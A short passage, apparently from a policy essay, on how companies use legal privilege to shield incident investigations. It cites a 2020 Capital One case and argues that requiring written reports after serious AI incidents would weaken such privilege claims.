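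Companies can already get some protection by having their lawyers commission an investigation and claiming legal privilege over the results. Anthropic may redact privileged material under its agreement with METR, so claiming privilege could also keep an investigation out of METR's public reports. American courts don't always accept such claims. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. If regulators required a written investigation after every serious incident, developers would find it much harder to argue that the report existed only to help their lawyers.
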